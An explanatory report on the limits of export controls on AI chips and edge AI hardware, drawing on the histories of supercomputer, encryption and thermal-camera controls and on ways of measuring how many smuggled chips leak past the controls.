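# Limits of controlling widely distributed inputs to advanced AI systems

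## Which physical inputs do AI systems depend on, and how is trade in them controlled?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a product, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Governments have long used such rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The United States and its allies have also tried to keep ordinary electronics out of Russian weapons, and China has imposed its own controls on drone parts.

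This approach is attractive for AI because AI depends on physical computers. Anyone who has a finished model's file can copy it at almost no cost, but someone has to manufacture, ship and plug in the computers that produce and run it, and officials can in principle step in at each of those points. The hardware ranges from the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and come from a single Dutch company, ASML, to a small $249 robotics computer that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells through resellers around the world. Governments apply the same legal tools at both ends of that range.

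### Training a model and running it

A model consists of numbers called weights, which a computer multiplies with an input, such as a picture or a sentence, to get an output. Training means finding the weights. The computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this many times. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips and weeks or months. The chips must constantly exchange results, so the links between them matter as well as the speed of each chip. Running the trained model, called inference, only applies the finished weights to new inputs.

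The hardware needed for inference depends on the size of the model. A language model with 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3, takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. NVIDIA's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes five chips just to hold the model. A compact vision model that detects people or vehicles in pictures may have about three million weights, which take up three megabytes at one byte each, about the size of a phone photograph. Analysing one picture takes roughly ten billion operations, so analysing thirty pictures a second takes 300 billion operations per second. An H100 can do more than 6,000 times that many.

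The small model needs so little computing power because its task is narrow. It takes pictures of a fixed size, recognises a short list of things, and needs no other knowledge. It also had to be trained only once. Withholding H100s therefore hurts an organisation that wants to train or serve large models, but has little effect on someone who wants to run a small one inside a drone. The difference is smaller for a robot that must plan or follow spoken instructions, because those tasks need bigger models, although a robot with a good radio link can send the heavy computation to a distant data centre.

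### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The H100 is a typical data-centre AI chip, a high-end processor that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models. Its supply chain begins with lithography, in which a machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns, and ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet light. *The Commerce Control List*, in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, covers every lithography machine with a light source shorter than 193 nanometres. It also covers some machines at longer wavelengths, if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align one layer on the next to within 1.5 nanometres. Further entries cover the masks that carry the pattern and the thin films that protect the masks. Japan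 added advanced lithography equipment to its own control list in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls.

The machines go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips other companies design. Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes it. The chip has 80 billion transistors, according to *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a datasheet from PNY, which sells Nvidia's cards.

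The H100 needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package, because the processor would otherwise sit idle waiting for data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. The version of the H100 for large servers reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. US export controls also apply to high-bandwidth memory sold separately if it moves more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of package.

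Next, a server maker mounts four or eight of the finished chips in one machine, and finally the servers go into a data centre. Each chip can draw 700 watts, so the chips need up to 5.6 kilowatts in an eight-chip server and seven megawatts in a data centre with 10,000 of them, not counting cooling. The owner can then rent the chips to customers who use them over the internet.

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few producers that controlling them controls everyone downstream. Lithography is the clearest case, and advanced foundries and high-bandwidth memory come close. Servers are not a chokepoint, because many companies assemble them and many more trade in them.

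### From mass-market parts to a robot

An AI-guided robot or drone is built around an edge AI module, a small, cheap computer that runs AI models inside a device. Nvidia's Jetson line is the best known. A camera, usually with the type of sensor used in phones, sends images to the module. The module identifies what the images show and sends instructions to a controller, which drives the electric motors. Lithium batteries similar to those in power tools and electric bicycles supply the power.

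Most of these parts have many makers and millions of civilian buyers. The main exception is the strong permanent magnets in the motors, which use rare-earth metals. China dominates both the refining of those metals and the making of the magnets. The module's processor is made in a foundry, so there is also a chokepoint early in its supply chain, but finished modules are not scarce in shops. Assembling the parts doesn't require a special factory.

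The remaining input is the trained model, and for small vision tasks a developer can often download one free. US export law mostly does not restrict such files. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats software that is open to the public without restriction as "published" and outside its regulations, with narrow exceptions such as some encryption software and files for making gun parts. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, it created a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

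### The four kinds of rule

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, a company may export without a licence unless the regulations require one. Whether they do depends mainly on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. Other countries' systems are similar, and the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) has the same broad categories for electronics and computers.

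Product-based export controls use a list that describes goods by their technical features, and exporters check their products against it. Goods under US jurisdiction that match no entry are labelled EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations, and can usually be exported without a licence.

Whether an item on the list needs a licence also depends on its destination. A chart shows which entries need one for which countries, so the same chip may go freely to one country and need a licence for another. For embargoed places, the destination matters far more than the product. BIS has added long lists of everyday goods, most of them EAR99, that need a licence for Russia and Belarus but could go almost anywhere else without one.

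BIS controls some exports by naming end users. Its Entity List covers organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence, sometimes even with goods that otherwise need none. It also keeps an Unverified List of buyers whose good faith it could not confirm through an end-use check, in which officials visit or make inquiries to establish that a buyer is real and still holds the goods. Other end-user rules depend on who owns the buyer. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS confirmed that advanced AI chips need a licence when the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer's data centre is.

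Governments can also control exports by end use, an approach officials call the catch-all because it can cover goods that appear on no list. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) forbids unlicensed exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. Its rule on military use covers a set list of items for China, but every item under US jurisdiction for Russia and Belarus. BIS can also write to a single company and require a licence for any product when it sees what it calls an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion, which is the movement of a lawfully sold product to a forbidden user, place or use.

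The catch-all's weakness is that it applies only to a person who knowingly ships to a forbidden end use, so much depends on what the seller knows or has reason to know. End-use monitoring is meant to supply that knowledge by checking, before or after a sale, who holds a product and what it is used for. This can be demanding, as shown by the conditions BIS attached to sales of some AI chips to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen its customers, including those who only have remote access, and the exporter must hand over a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

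### Reaching goods made abroad

An H100 can travel from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in China without entering the United States, so an ordinary export rule would not cover it. The foreign-direct product rule extends US law to foreign goods made with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, in the text of November 2024, apply two tests to advanced chips. To meet the product test, a chip must reach the US performance limits and must be made directly from specified US technology or software, or in a plant with a "major component" made that way. Major components include any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Since American firms supply such equipment to practically every advanced foundry, nearly all chips above the limits meet this test. The destination test is met if the seller knows that the chip is going to a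 restricted country, or to a company with its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country.

A separate provision covers foreign products that contain controlled American parts, usually when those parts make up more than 25% of the product's value. The threshold drops to 10% for products going to a few embargoed countries. Both provisions require some American input, so neither covers a motor that a Chinese company designs and builds with Chinese parts and tools.

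### How a speed threshold works

To decide which chips are powerful enough to need a licence, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of these operations. The formula includes a factor of two because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Weighting by bit length keeps a chip from looking faster just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

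For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero, and BIS counts speed without it. In the chip's datasheet, NVIDIA (2024) states that speeds without sparsity are half as high. So:

1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion operations per second

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The 8-bit figure of 3,958 trillion gives the same result. In the rule text of August 2026, the strictest control applies to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and the H100 scores more than three times that. The limit drops to 1,600 for chips with a performance density of at least 5.92, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. A chip that scores exactly 1,600 therefore meets the density threshold if its processor measures about 270 square millimetres or less. Without the density test, a designer could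 split a powerful chip into smaller ones, each under 4,800, and sell a buyer more of them.

BIS does not always refuse licences for chips above the threshold, and it now considers some chips with a TPP under 21,000 for China case by case. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from the control, whatever their density, if companies neither design nor market them for data centres. BIS included this exemption deliberately, and US regulators had a reason to want something like it. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) dropped an earlier speed measure partly because it treated cheap off-the-shelf computers as equivalent to special-order machines of much greater military value.

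### When the product is cheap, common and resold

All four kinds of rule are easiest to apply when a few sellers make a few large sales to buyers they know. They are harder to apply to a product that costs $249 and changes hands several times.

As ordinary goods get faster, they approach the threshold set by a product rule, and the regulator must either raise it or start licensing consumer electronics. Destination rules formally bind resellers too, but the manufacturer may know only the first country a product is shipped to. A list of forbidden buyers helps a company that signs contracts with its customers, but it is much less useful to a web shop that takes card payments, particularly when a blacklisted firm can buy through a new company that is not on the list. End-use rules are the hardest to apply because they depend on what the seller knows, and a seller has little reason to learn much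 about a customer who spends $249.

BIS expected its 2026 policy on chips for China to bring in about 100 extra licence applications a year, each taking 29.7 minutes to fill in. If exporters sold a million small modules a year to separate buyers abroad and needed the same form for every sale, they would spend about 495,000 hours a year on the forms, the working time of about 250 people. Officials would need additional time to check the buyers.

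## What makes a product controllable, and what happened when earlier controlled products became common?

In the 1980s, governments faced the problem of controlling computers that had become cheap and common. The United States required a licence to send almost any computer to a communist country, while factories around the world were making millions of personal computers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department dropped the requirement for the first of these, including the IBM PC-XT. It kept controls on supercomputers, which a few firms sold in small numbers for tens of millions of dollars each.

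Officials then had to decide how to distinguish supercomputers from personal computers. For some years they and their Japanese counterparts kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. Later they used a speed threshold, and manufacturers complained that ordinary workstations kept exceeding it. In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a study to find a more defensible method.

### The level below which control is futile

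*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University report, starts from three conditions that a computer control needs. A problem of great importance to national security must require fast computers, and a hostile country must have the scientists and industry to work on that problem. A computer that can design a fighter aircraft, for example, is of little use to a country that can't build one. Without these two conditions, a control has no purpose. The computers must also have features that let officials control them, or the control will have no effect.

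US rules of the time measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of the total processing performance that BIS uses for AI chips. Goodman and colleagues looked for a floor and a ceiling for the control limit on that scale. The floor is the speed of the fastest machine that sellers and officials cannot realistically keep track of, or of the fastest machine the rival already has, whichever is higher. The ceiling is the lowest speed above the floor that an important military task needs, because a higher limit would let the rival buy machines fast enough for that task.

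The estimated floor for mid-1995, below which a determined buyer could get a computer despite the controls, was 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The legal limit was 1,500, so officials were spending effort on licences for machines that such a buyer could get anyway. Above the floor, a group of weapons-research tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000.

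Whether a machine falls below the floor depends mostly on ordinary commercial facts such as its size, its price and the number sold. Small computers are easier to move than large ones, which may also need liquid cooling and special power supplies. Cheap computers have more buyers. Goodman and colleagues considered about half a million dollars an important boundary, because many university and company departments could spend that much without outside approval. A company can easily keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands, and companies' estimates of when tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand.

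The sales channel also affects control. A manufacturer that ships directly to customers can track a machine from the factory to its installation, while one that sells in bulk to dealers may never learn who the final customer is. Machines also change hands as they age. One maker of high-end computers said that customers removed half of its systems within four years, and the maker may then lose track of them.

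Some owners could also make a computer more powerful after buying it. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand Challenge machines and was confident that it knew where nearly all of them were. But an owner could buy a small version, below the legal limit, and add processors without the company's help, so the company could know where a machine was without knowing how fast it was. Goodman and colleagues estimated that such a product became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, once enough units were in use and a second-hand market had formed.

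Their calculation mostly left out clusters, which buyers could build by linking many ordinary workstations to reach high speeds. Most clusters contained no part that anyone could control. But the links between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than those inside an integrated machine, so clusters suited jobs that split into independent pieces. Similarly, training a large AI model depends on fast links in a way that running small models on many devices does not.

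The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study lacked evidence that fast computers were available worldwide, or that the government didn't have the resources to control them. The objection has some force, because the researchers had about three months and their estimates of how many machines a company could track came from companies that wanted to sell more of them. But their method doesn't depend on those numbers, and they advised officials to recalculate both bounds at least once a year.

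The follow-up study *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) concluded that controls on computer hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. Many military tasks used fast computers, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country would pursue, and that enforceable limits on computing power would seriously hinder.

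### What mass production does to the properties of AI computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the related argument that computing power is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, because AI chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable and come from a few firms. Mass production affects these properties in very different ways.

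Wide distribution weakens detectability more than the other properties that make a product controllable. Training a large model is hard to hide because it concentrates so many chips and so much power in one place. A single edge AI module inside a robot needs no special building or power supply, so a million modules spread among a million owners may add up to a great deal of computing power without anything an inspector would notice.

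Hardware is excludable because a chip can be in only one place at a time, so a seller can refuse to hand it over. This is true even of a $249 computer. But refusal works only if every seller refuses, including later resellers and owners of used units, so in practice hardware mostly stops being excludable once it is mass-produced.

A mass-produced chip is still quantifiable in that its datasheet lists its speed, but officials cannot add up what a buyer owns if the buyer bought the chips in small lots from many shops.

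Of the features that make a product controllable, a small number of suppliers lasts best as the product becomes common, since a firm can make ten million units without gaining a competitor. But having few suppliers may not help much on its own, as computers in the 1990s showed. American firms and their foreign licensees designed nearly all of the microprocessors used in fast computers, because each new design cost billions of dollars, yet Goodman and colleagues judged many of the machines built from those processors to be uncontrollable. A government with power over the only supplier can stop all sales of a product or demand a slower version, but it cannot easily choose between buyers once the product sells by the million through dealers.

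Sastry and colleagues themselves recommended leaving small-scale computing out of such governance. Data-centre AI chips are a harder case. Nvidia sells them by the million, far beyond the few thousand units at which computer makers in 1995 expected to lose track of their machines. The chips' price, the servers they need and the power they draw still make a large installation easier to control than a product sold in shops, although few of these advantages apply to a single chip.

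### Computers: a limit that rose almost a thousandfold

The US limit on computer exports shows how a government responds when the performance of widely available computers keeps rising. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), written for the research service of the US Congress, gives the following history of the speed above which exporting a computer to a country such as China or Russia needed a licence.

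| Date of rule or announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The export limit on computer speed doubled about once a year for ten years because of the market for office machines. Supercomputer makers had once designed their own processors, but by the mid-1990s they could not match the spending on processors for workstations and personal computers, so they built large machines from those processors instead. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. If the 1992 limit had stayed in place, exporters would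 have needed licences for office computers.

Buyers also got around the limits. The 1996 rules distinguished between civilian and military customers, so they relied on sellers to know which was which. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for Sarov, the closed town where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them from the weapons laboratory to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and it came back to the United States that November. These computers were large enough for the government to learn where they had gone and argue about their return, which would hardly have been possible with desktop computers.

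The government did not always wait for the market before raising a limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the last increase in the table. The president's report to Congress had justified it by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, close to the new limit. When GAO's auditors asked the companies, only Unisys was making such a server, and several had no plans to. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase.

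The market near the new limit was also small enough to control. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. Few sellers, few sales and known customers are conditions that favour control under the 1995 tests. Defense Department officials told GAO that they had chosen the level based on the market and what they thought they could control, without working out which military tasks the newly decontrolled computers could perform.

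The State Department replied that the details didn't matter, because buyers could link smaller computers into clusters and so nobody could control high-performance computing any longer. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had found that a cluster was not equivalent to a single fast machine. GAO had itself called the control system ineffective because of clustering in December 2000, but in 2002 it stressed how much labour a home-made cluster took to run. On the evidence of 2002, GAO had the better case that clusters could not yet replace single fast machines. The State Department was right about where computing was heading, since builders of supercomputers have relied on clusters of mass-market processors ever since.

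The auditors also worried that the United States had raised its limit without the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of governments that agrees on lists of controlled goods. The group's limit was still 28,000, and State Department officials feared that agreement on other goods would become harder. In this case the other members followed within a year. BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the group's December 2002 revisions raised its limit to 190,000 as well.

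The government kept some control over the fastest computers and over exports to a few destinations. Computers above 190,000 MTOPS still needed a licence for China and Russia, and exports to embargoed countries remained almost entirely closed. BIS treated components in a similar way. In its *December 2005 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2006), it dropped a control on fast connections between chips because manufacturers had built them into mass-market products, but it still required licences for countries that the United States classed as supporters of terrorism. A short list of forbidden destinations is easy to maintain because most sellers have no business there, but it doesn't stop a dealer elsewhere from reselling to those destinations.

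### Encryption: a product without a factory

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. The key's length in bits determines how many keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer that tests a million keys a second can try them all in under 13 days. Each additional bit doubles the work, and at 128 bits trying every key is infeasible.

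Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export mass-market software only with keys of about 40 bits, so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. But the mathematical methods were public, a competent programmer anywhere could turn them into software, and copying the software was free. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann and dropped the case in 1996. Online shopping and banking then gave millions of people a reason to want strong encryption.

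The government loosened its export controls on encryption in steps. Executive Order 13026 of November 1996 moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the maker promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail products with keys of any length to nearly every country after a single technical review. Programmers who put encryption source code on the internet usually only had to tell the department where it was.

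The remaining controls were mainly paperwork, embargoes, and licences for some specialised products sold to foreign governments. Encryption was the least controllable of the three products from the start, because officials had no factory or shipment to inspect. In this respect, it is more like the downloadable weights of a small AI model than like a chip.

The weakened versions did harm long after the limit ended. In 2015 security researchers found that many web servers still accepted export-strength keys and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

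### Thermal cameras: selling a slow version

A thermal camera makes pictures from the heat objects give off, so it works in darkness and through smoke. Early models needed expensive hand-made parts and equipment to keep the detector extremely cold. According to BIS (2006), uncooled detectors changed this, and American firms' commercial sales of imaging and sensor products rose by 55.5% between 2001 and 2005. Firefighters, hunters, doctors, building inspectors and armies all used the cameras.

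The United States required a licence to send fast uncooled thermal cameras to any country except Canada. By 2009 exporters could send slow ones, which take no more than nine pictures a second, to almost any country without a licence. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.5 metres between pictures at nine a second, but only 23 centimetres at sixty, so the slower rate makes it much harder for a weapon to follow a vehicle. A firefighter looking for a person in a smoky room can still use the slower camera. Manufacturers often sold the same model in a fast and a slow version.

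Under the export controls on fast thermal cameras, most licences were for sales to US allies. BIS reported in its *Thermal Imaging Industry Brief* that thermal cameras were the largest single category of Commerce Department licences in fiscal year 2005, and that 67% of the licences approved from 2001 to 2005 were for the European Union and Japan. US firms reported that their exports of uncooled cameras had fallen by about 64%, and blamed the controls. Major producers said they had moved production abroad or were considering it. Firms have an interest in blaming regulation, and European, Japanese and Chinese competitors were growing in any case, but requiring licences for sales that were mostly to allies gave those competitors an obvious opportunity to win customers.

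In a rule in the Federal Register (2009), BIS dropped most licence requirements for exporting cameras to 36 countries if the cameras took up to 60 pictures a second and had up to 111,000 detector elements, which are roughly equivalent to pixels. Exporters still had to report twice a year who had received the cameras, with serial numbers where they existed. A seller who knew that a camera was for a military user, or for building into a foreign weapon, still needed a licence for any country except Canada. BIS also added slow cameras to the goods that needed a licence for certain military uses in China. It began to control software that could raise a camera's speed above nine pictures a second, because an update can remove a limit set in software.

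Three years later, in its *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012), BIS found that buyers could get uncooled cameras and detectors of every size from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. It listed Belarus, China, India, Israel, Singapore and Taiwan as non-member producers of night-vision equipment, though Israel, Singapore and Taiwan had agreed to follow the group's rules. BIS also found that the number of elements in an uncooled detector did not indicate military use, although its own 2009 rule relied on that number. Sales of uncooled cameras jumped between 2009 and 2010, just after the rule changed, but they also jumped inside the United States, so looser export rules cannot be the whole explanation.

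In 2016 BIS extended its licence rule for military users to more cameras. Its *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) reversed much of that rule by ending the requirement for most sales to the armed forces of close allies. BIS explained that the cameras had become mainstream products that companies also made in China, and that people had used them to check for fever during the COVID-19 pandemic. It had approved thousands of licence applications for sales to these allies over the previous decade and refused none.

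BIS still required licences for detector arrays, the camera's main component, even for those allies. It also kept the requirement for cameras that go into foreign weapons. The same rule added a control on extremely fast cameras, which record at rates such as 205,000 pictures a second and can help in nuclear weapons work. As thermal cameras became common, BIS shifted its attention to their main component and to more advanced equipment that few people need.

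### Delay as the aim

These controls did not keep rivals from ever getting the products, but officials and their advisers often had a more modest aim. Goodman and colleagues named slowing a rival down as one of the main justifications for controlling fast computers. A rival has to either settle for worse technology or evade the control, which means paying more, waiting longer, risking detection and going without the maker's training and repairs. On this view, the floor is the speed below which the extra trouble is too small to matter.

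The Soviet Union is the best evidence that delay can be worthwhile. Its most powerful computer in series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, performed 94 million calculations a second, while the American Cray-1 of 1976 had a peak of 160 million. Western governments had coordinated their controls since 1949, and the researchers found few cases in which a hostile country secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. It is unclear how much of the gap the controls caused, because the Soviet electronics industry was also weak for other reasons.

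Strict controls on a finished product can also give a country a reason to build its own from uncontrolled parts, as happened in India. In 1986 the United States let India have a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but with safeguards that prevented general use by Indian scientists. Partly out of frustration with these conditions, Indian engineers began to build their own machines from processors sold on the open market. By 1992 they had one with a peak of 1.5 billion calculations a second, and they later sold newer models abroad, including to Russia.

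The 1995 forecasts also allow a rough estimate of how long a computer control could last. Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. At that pace it would have passed 10,000 MTOPS in about 1998, so a well-placed limit in 1995 could have denied a rival a military task that needed that much performance for roughly three years. That delay could matter a great deal to the design of a particular weapon, provided that the United States used the time. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended giving American users new computers well before their foreign counterparts could get them.

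The delay a control causes is a fair defence of it only if someone checks how long that delay is, and the US government did not. Laws and a Defense Department directive required regular assessments of how exported technology affected the military power of countries such as China. When GAO asked for these assessments in 2002, the department had not completed them.

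## What does a leakage rate measure?

To find out whether a control causes any delay, officials need to know how much of the product still reaches forbidden users. Analysts often express this as a leakage rate, the share of a controlled flow that reaches those users. But people use "leakage" for at least four quantities, and for the same smuggling, one can be 1% while another is 80%.

### Four measures of the same smuggling

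Suppose, using invented numbers, that manufacturers sell a million units of a chip each year at $1,000 each, and one country imports 40,000 of them. The supplying governments then ban exports to that country, and lawful imports stop. Smugglers now bring in 10,000 chips a year, which sell for $2,500 each, and the country's own factories make another 2,500 that are just as good.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
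|---|---|---|
| Share of world sales that smugglers divert | 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Smuggled share of the country's new supply | 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 2,500) | 80% |
| Imports compared with those before the control | 10,000 ÷ 40,000 | 25% |
| Extra price that buyers pay | (2,500 − 1,000) ÷ 1,000 | 150% |

If 10,000 chips were smuggled into a banned country, the manufacturer could truthfully say that 99% of its chips went to lawful customers. A critic could say that four out of five new chips in the country were smuggled, and an official could claim to have cut the country's imports by three quarters.

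The share of world sales indicates how hard enforcement will be, since inspectors are looking for one chip in a hundred. The smuggled share of supply shows how much of its supply the country would lose if smuggling stopped. The comparison with earlier imports comes closest to measuring what the control has achieved. The extra price shows how much the control burdens buyers who still get the product.

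The measures can also move in different directions. If world sales double and smuggling stays the same, the diverted share of world sales halves to 0.5%, but the banned country has as many chips as before. If the country's own factories raise their output from 2,500 chips to 30,000, it gets 40,000 chips a year, as many as before the ban. Yet the smuggled share of its supply falls from 80% to 25%, which makes the control appear more effective.

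The comparison with earlier imports depends on what the country would have bought without the control. If its demand would have grown to 100,000 chips, smugglers are meeting 10% of it rather than 25%. Researchers can estimate that demand by tracking similar goods that have no controls. *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for Russia. The result also depended on which imports were counted. Purchases from the sanctioning countries fell by 55%, but total imports of the same products fell by only 27% because some goods came by other routes.

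Counting in dollars can give a different answer from counting in chips. The invented country used to spend $40 million a year on imports and now spends $25 million, so its imports are at 63% of their old level by value, compared with 25% by number. The answer also depends on the period counted. If the country had already bought 100,000 chips before the ban and still uses them, one year's smuggling accounts for about 9% of the chips it then holds.

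Three of the four measures need the number of smuggled chips, which smugglers do not report. Researchers have to infer it from traces.

### What a captured weapon can prove

The most direct evidence comes from taking weapons apart. Conflict Armament Research, an independent organisation that documents weapons in war zones, photographs each item and records where and when its investigators saw it. To trace a part, it sends the photographs and markings to the manufacturer, as WTTL's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing* describes. The manufacturer's sales records may then show who first bought the part.

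A controlled part made after the ban and found in a banned country's weapon proves that someone got it past the control. An older part may have come from stock that the weapon's maker bought lawfully.

Finding smuggled chips in recovered weapons is almost no evidence of how often smuggled chips end up in weapons. Suppose investigators examine 20 drones and find the example chip in all of them. If the arms factory built 200 drones with one chip each, it used 0.02% of world sales. If it built 10,000, it used every chip the smugglers brought in. The 20 drones would look the same in both cases. They would also look the same if a control had stopped the factory from building most of its planned drones, because investigators can examine only drones that were built.

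The weapons are not a random sample either, because Conflict Armament Research sees only those that security forces have recovered, fighters have surrendered or someone has hidden. Its results therefore best show which parts and makers are involved. Militarnyi's *Russia assembles weapons from foreign components of several manufacturers* gives its tally as 650 different components from 144 manufacturers. This counts types of component, not the number of parts shipped.

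Western parts can therefore still turn up in weapons after imports have fallen sharply. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) report both in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* for goods on the common high-priority list. These are the ordinary electronic and mechanical goods that the United States, the EU, the UK and Japan most want to keep from Russian arms makers.

The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of captured parts as evidence of no smuggling. Grunewald and Fist (2025) point out in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that Ukrainian soldiers collect Russian weapons, but nobody in China has a similar reason to look for smuggled AI chips.

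### Comparing customs records

When goods cross a border, both the exporting and importing countries usually record them. Researchers can use one record to check the other, or to replace it if one government stops publishing. Russia has refused to publish product-level trade figures since 2022, so Risinger and Hilgenstock add up the exports to Russia that its trading partners report.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, used both records to look for goods that left the EU or the UK for Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan and never arrived. These shipments can travel overland through Russia, where a buyer can keep them.

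The exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade rarely match, even when nobody cheats. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Import values include freight and insurance, while export values do not, and customs officers check imports more closely because they collect taxes on them. Chupilkin and colleagues therefore used annual totals and looked for a sudden change in the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports, rather than relying on the level of that ratio.

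For example, suppose exporters normally record $100 million of sales to a neighbour of the banned country, and the neighbour records $105 million. After the ban, exporters record $200 million and the neighbour $126 million. At the usual ratio, the neighbour should have recorded $210 million, so $84 million of goods are missing. Subtracting imports from exports would give $74 million, because it ignores freight.

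This method can't detect goods that clear customs in the neighbouring country and then go on to the banned one. To find those, analysts look for "abnormal" trade. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Investigation into sanctions violations* describes treating exports over the previous three to five years as normal and presuming that any excess without another explanation ends up in Russia. If a neighbour's purchases of a product rise from $20 million to $60 million, the estimated diversion is $40 million. But if local firms' own demand had grown to $35 million, only $25 million was diverted.

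The method fails for large trading hubs. An extra $40 million is obvious in a country that normally buys $20 million, but in one that buys $5 billion it is an increase of less than 1% and looks like ordinary variation, so Risinger and Hilgenstock would not attribute rising shipments to Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates or Turkey to evasion.

Missing records cause another error. If a country stops reporting, its trade seems to vanish, and governments have a reason to obscure sales that might bring sanctions on their companies. Researchers can test whether these gaps affect a result by dropping every country that has them. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) did this in a study of Russia's shift from western to Pacific trading partners. It kept only the 66 partners that reported every month, and the result hardly changed. This test can't detect omissions by a country that reports every month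 but leaves out some sales.

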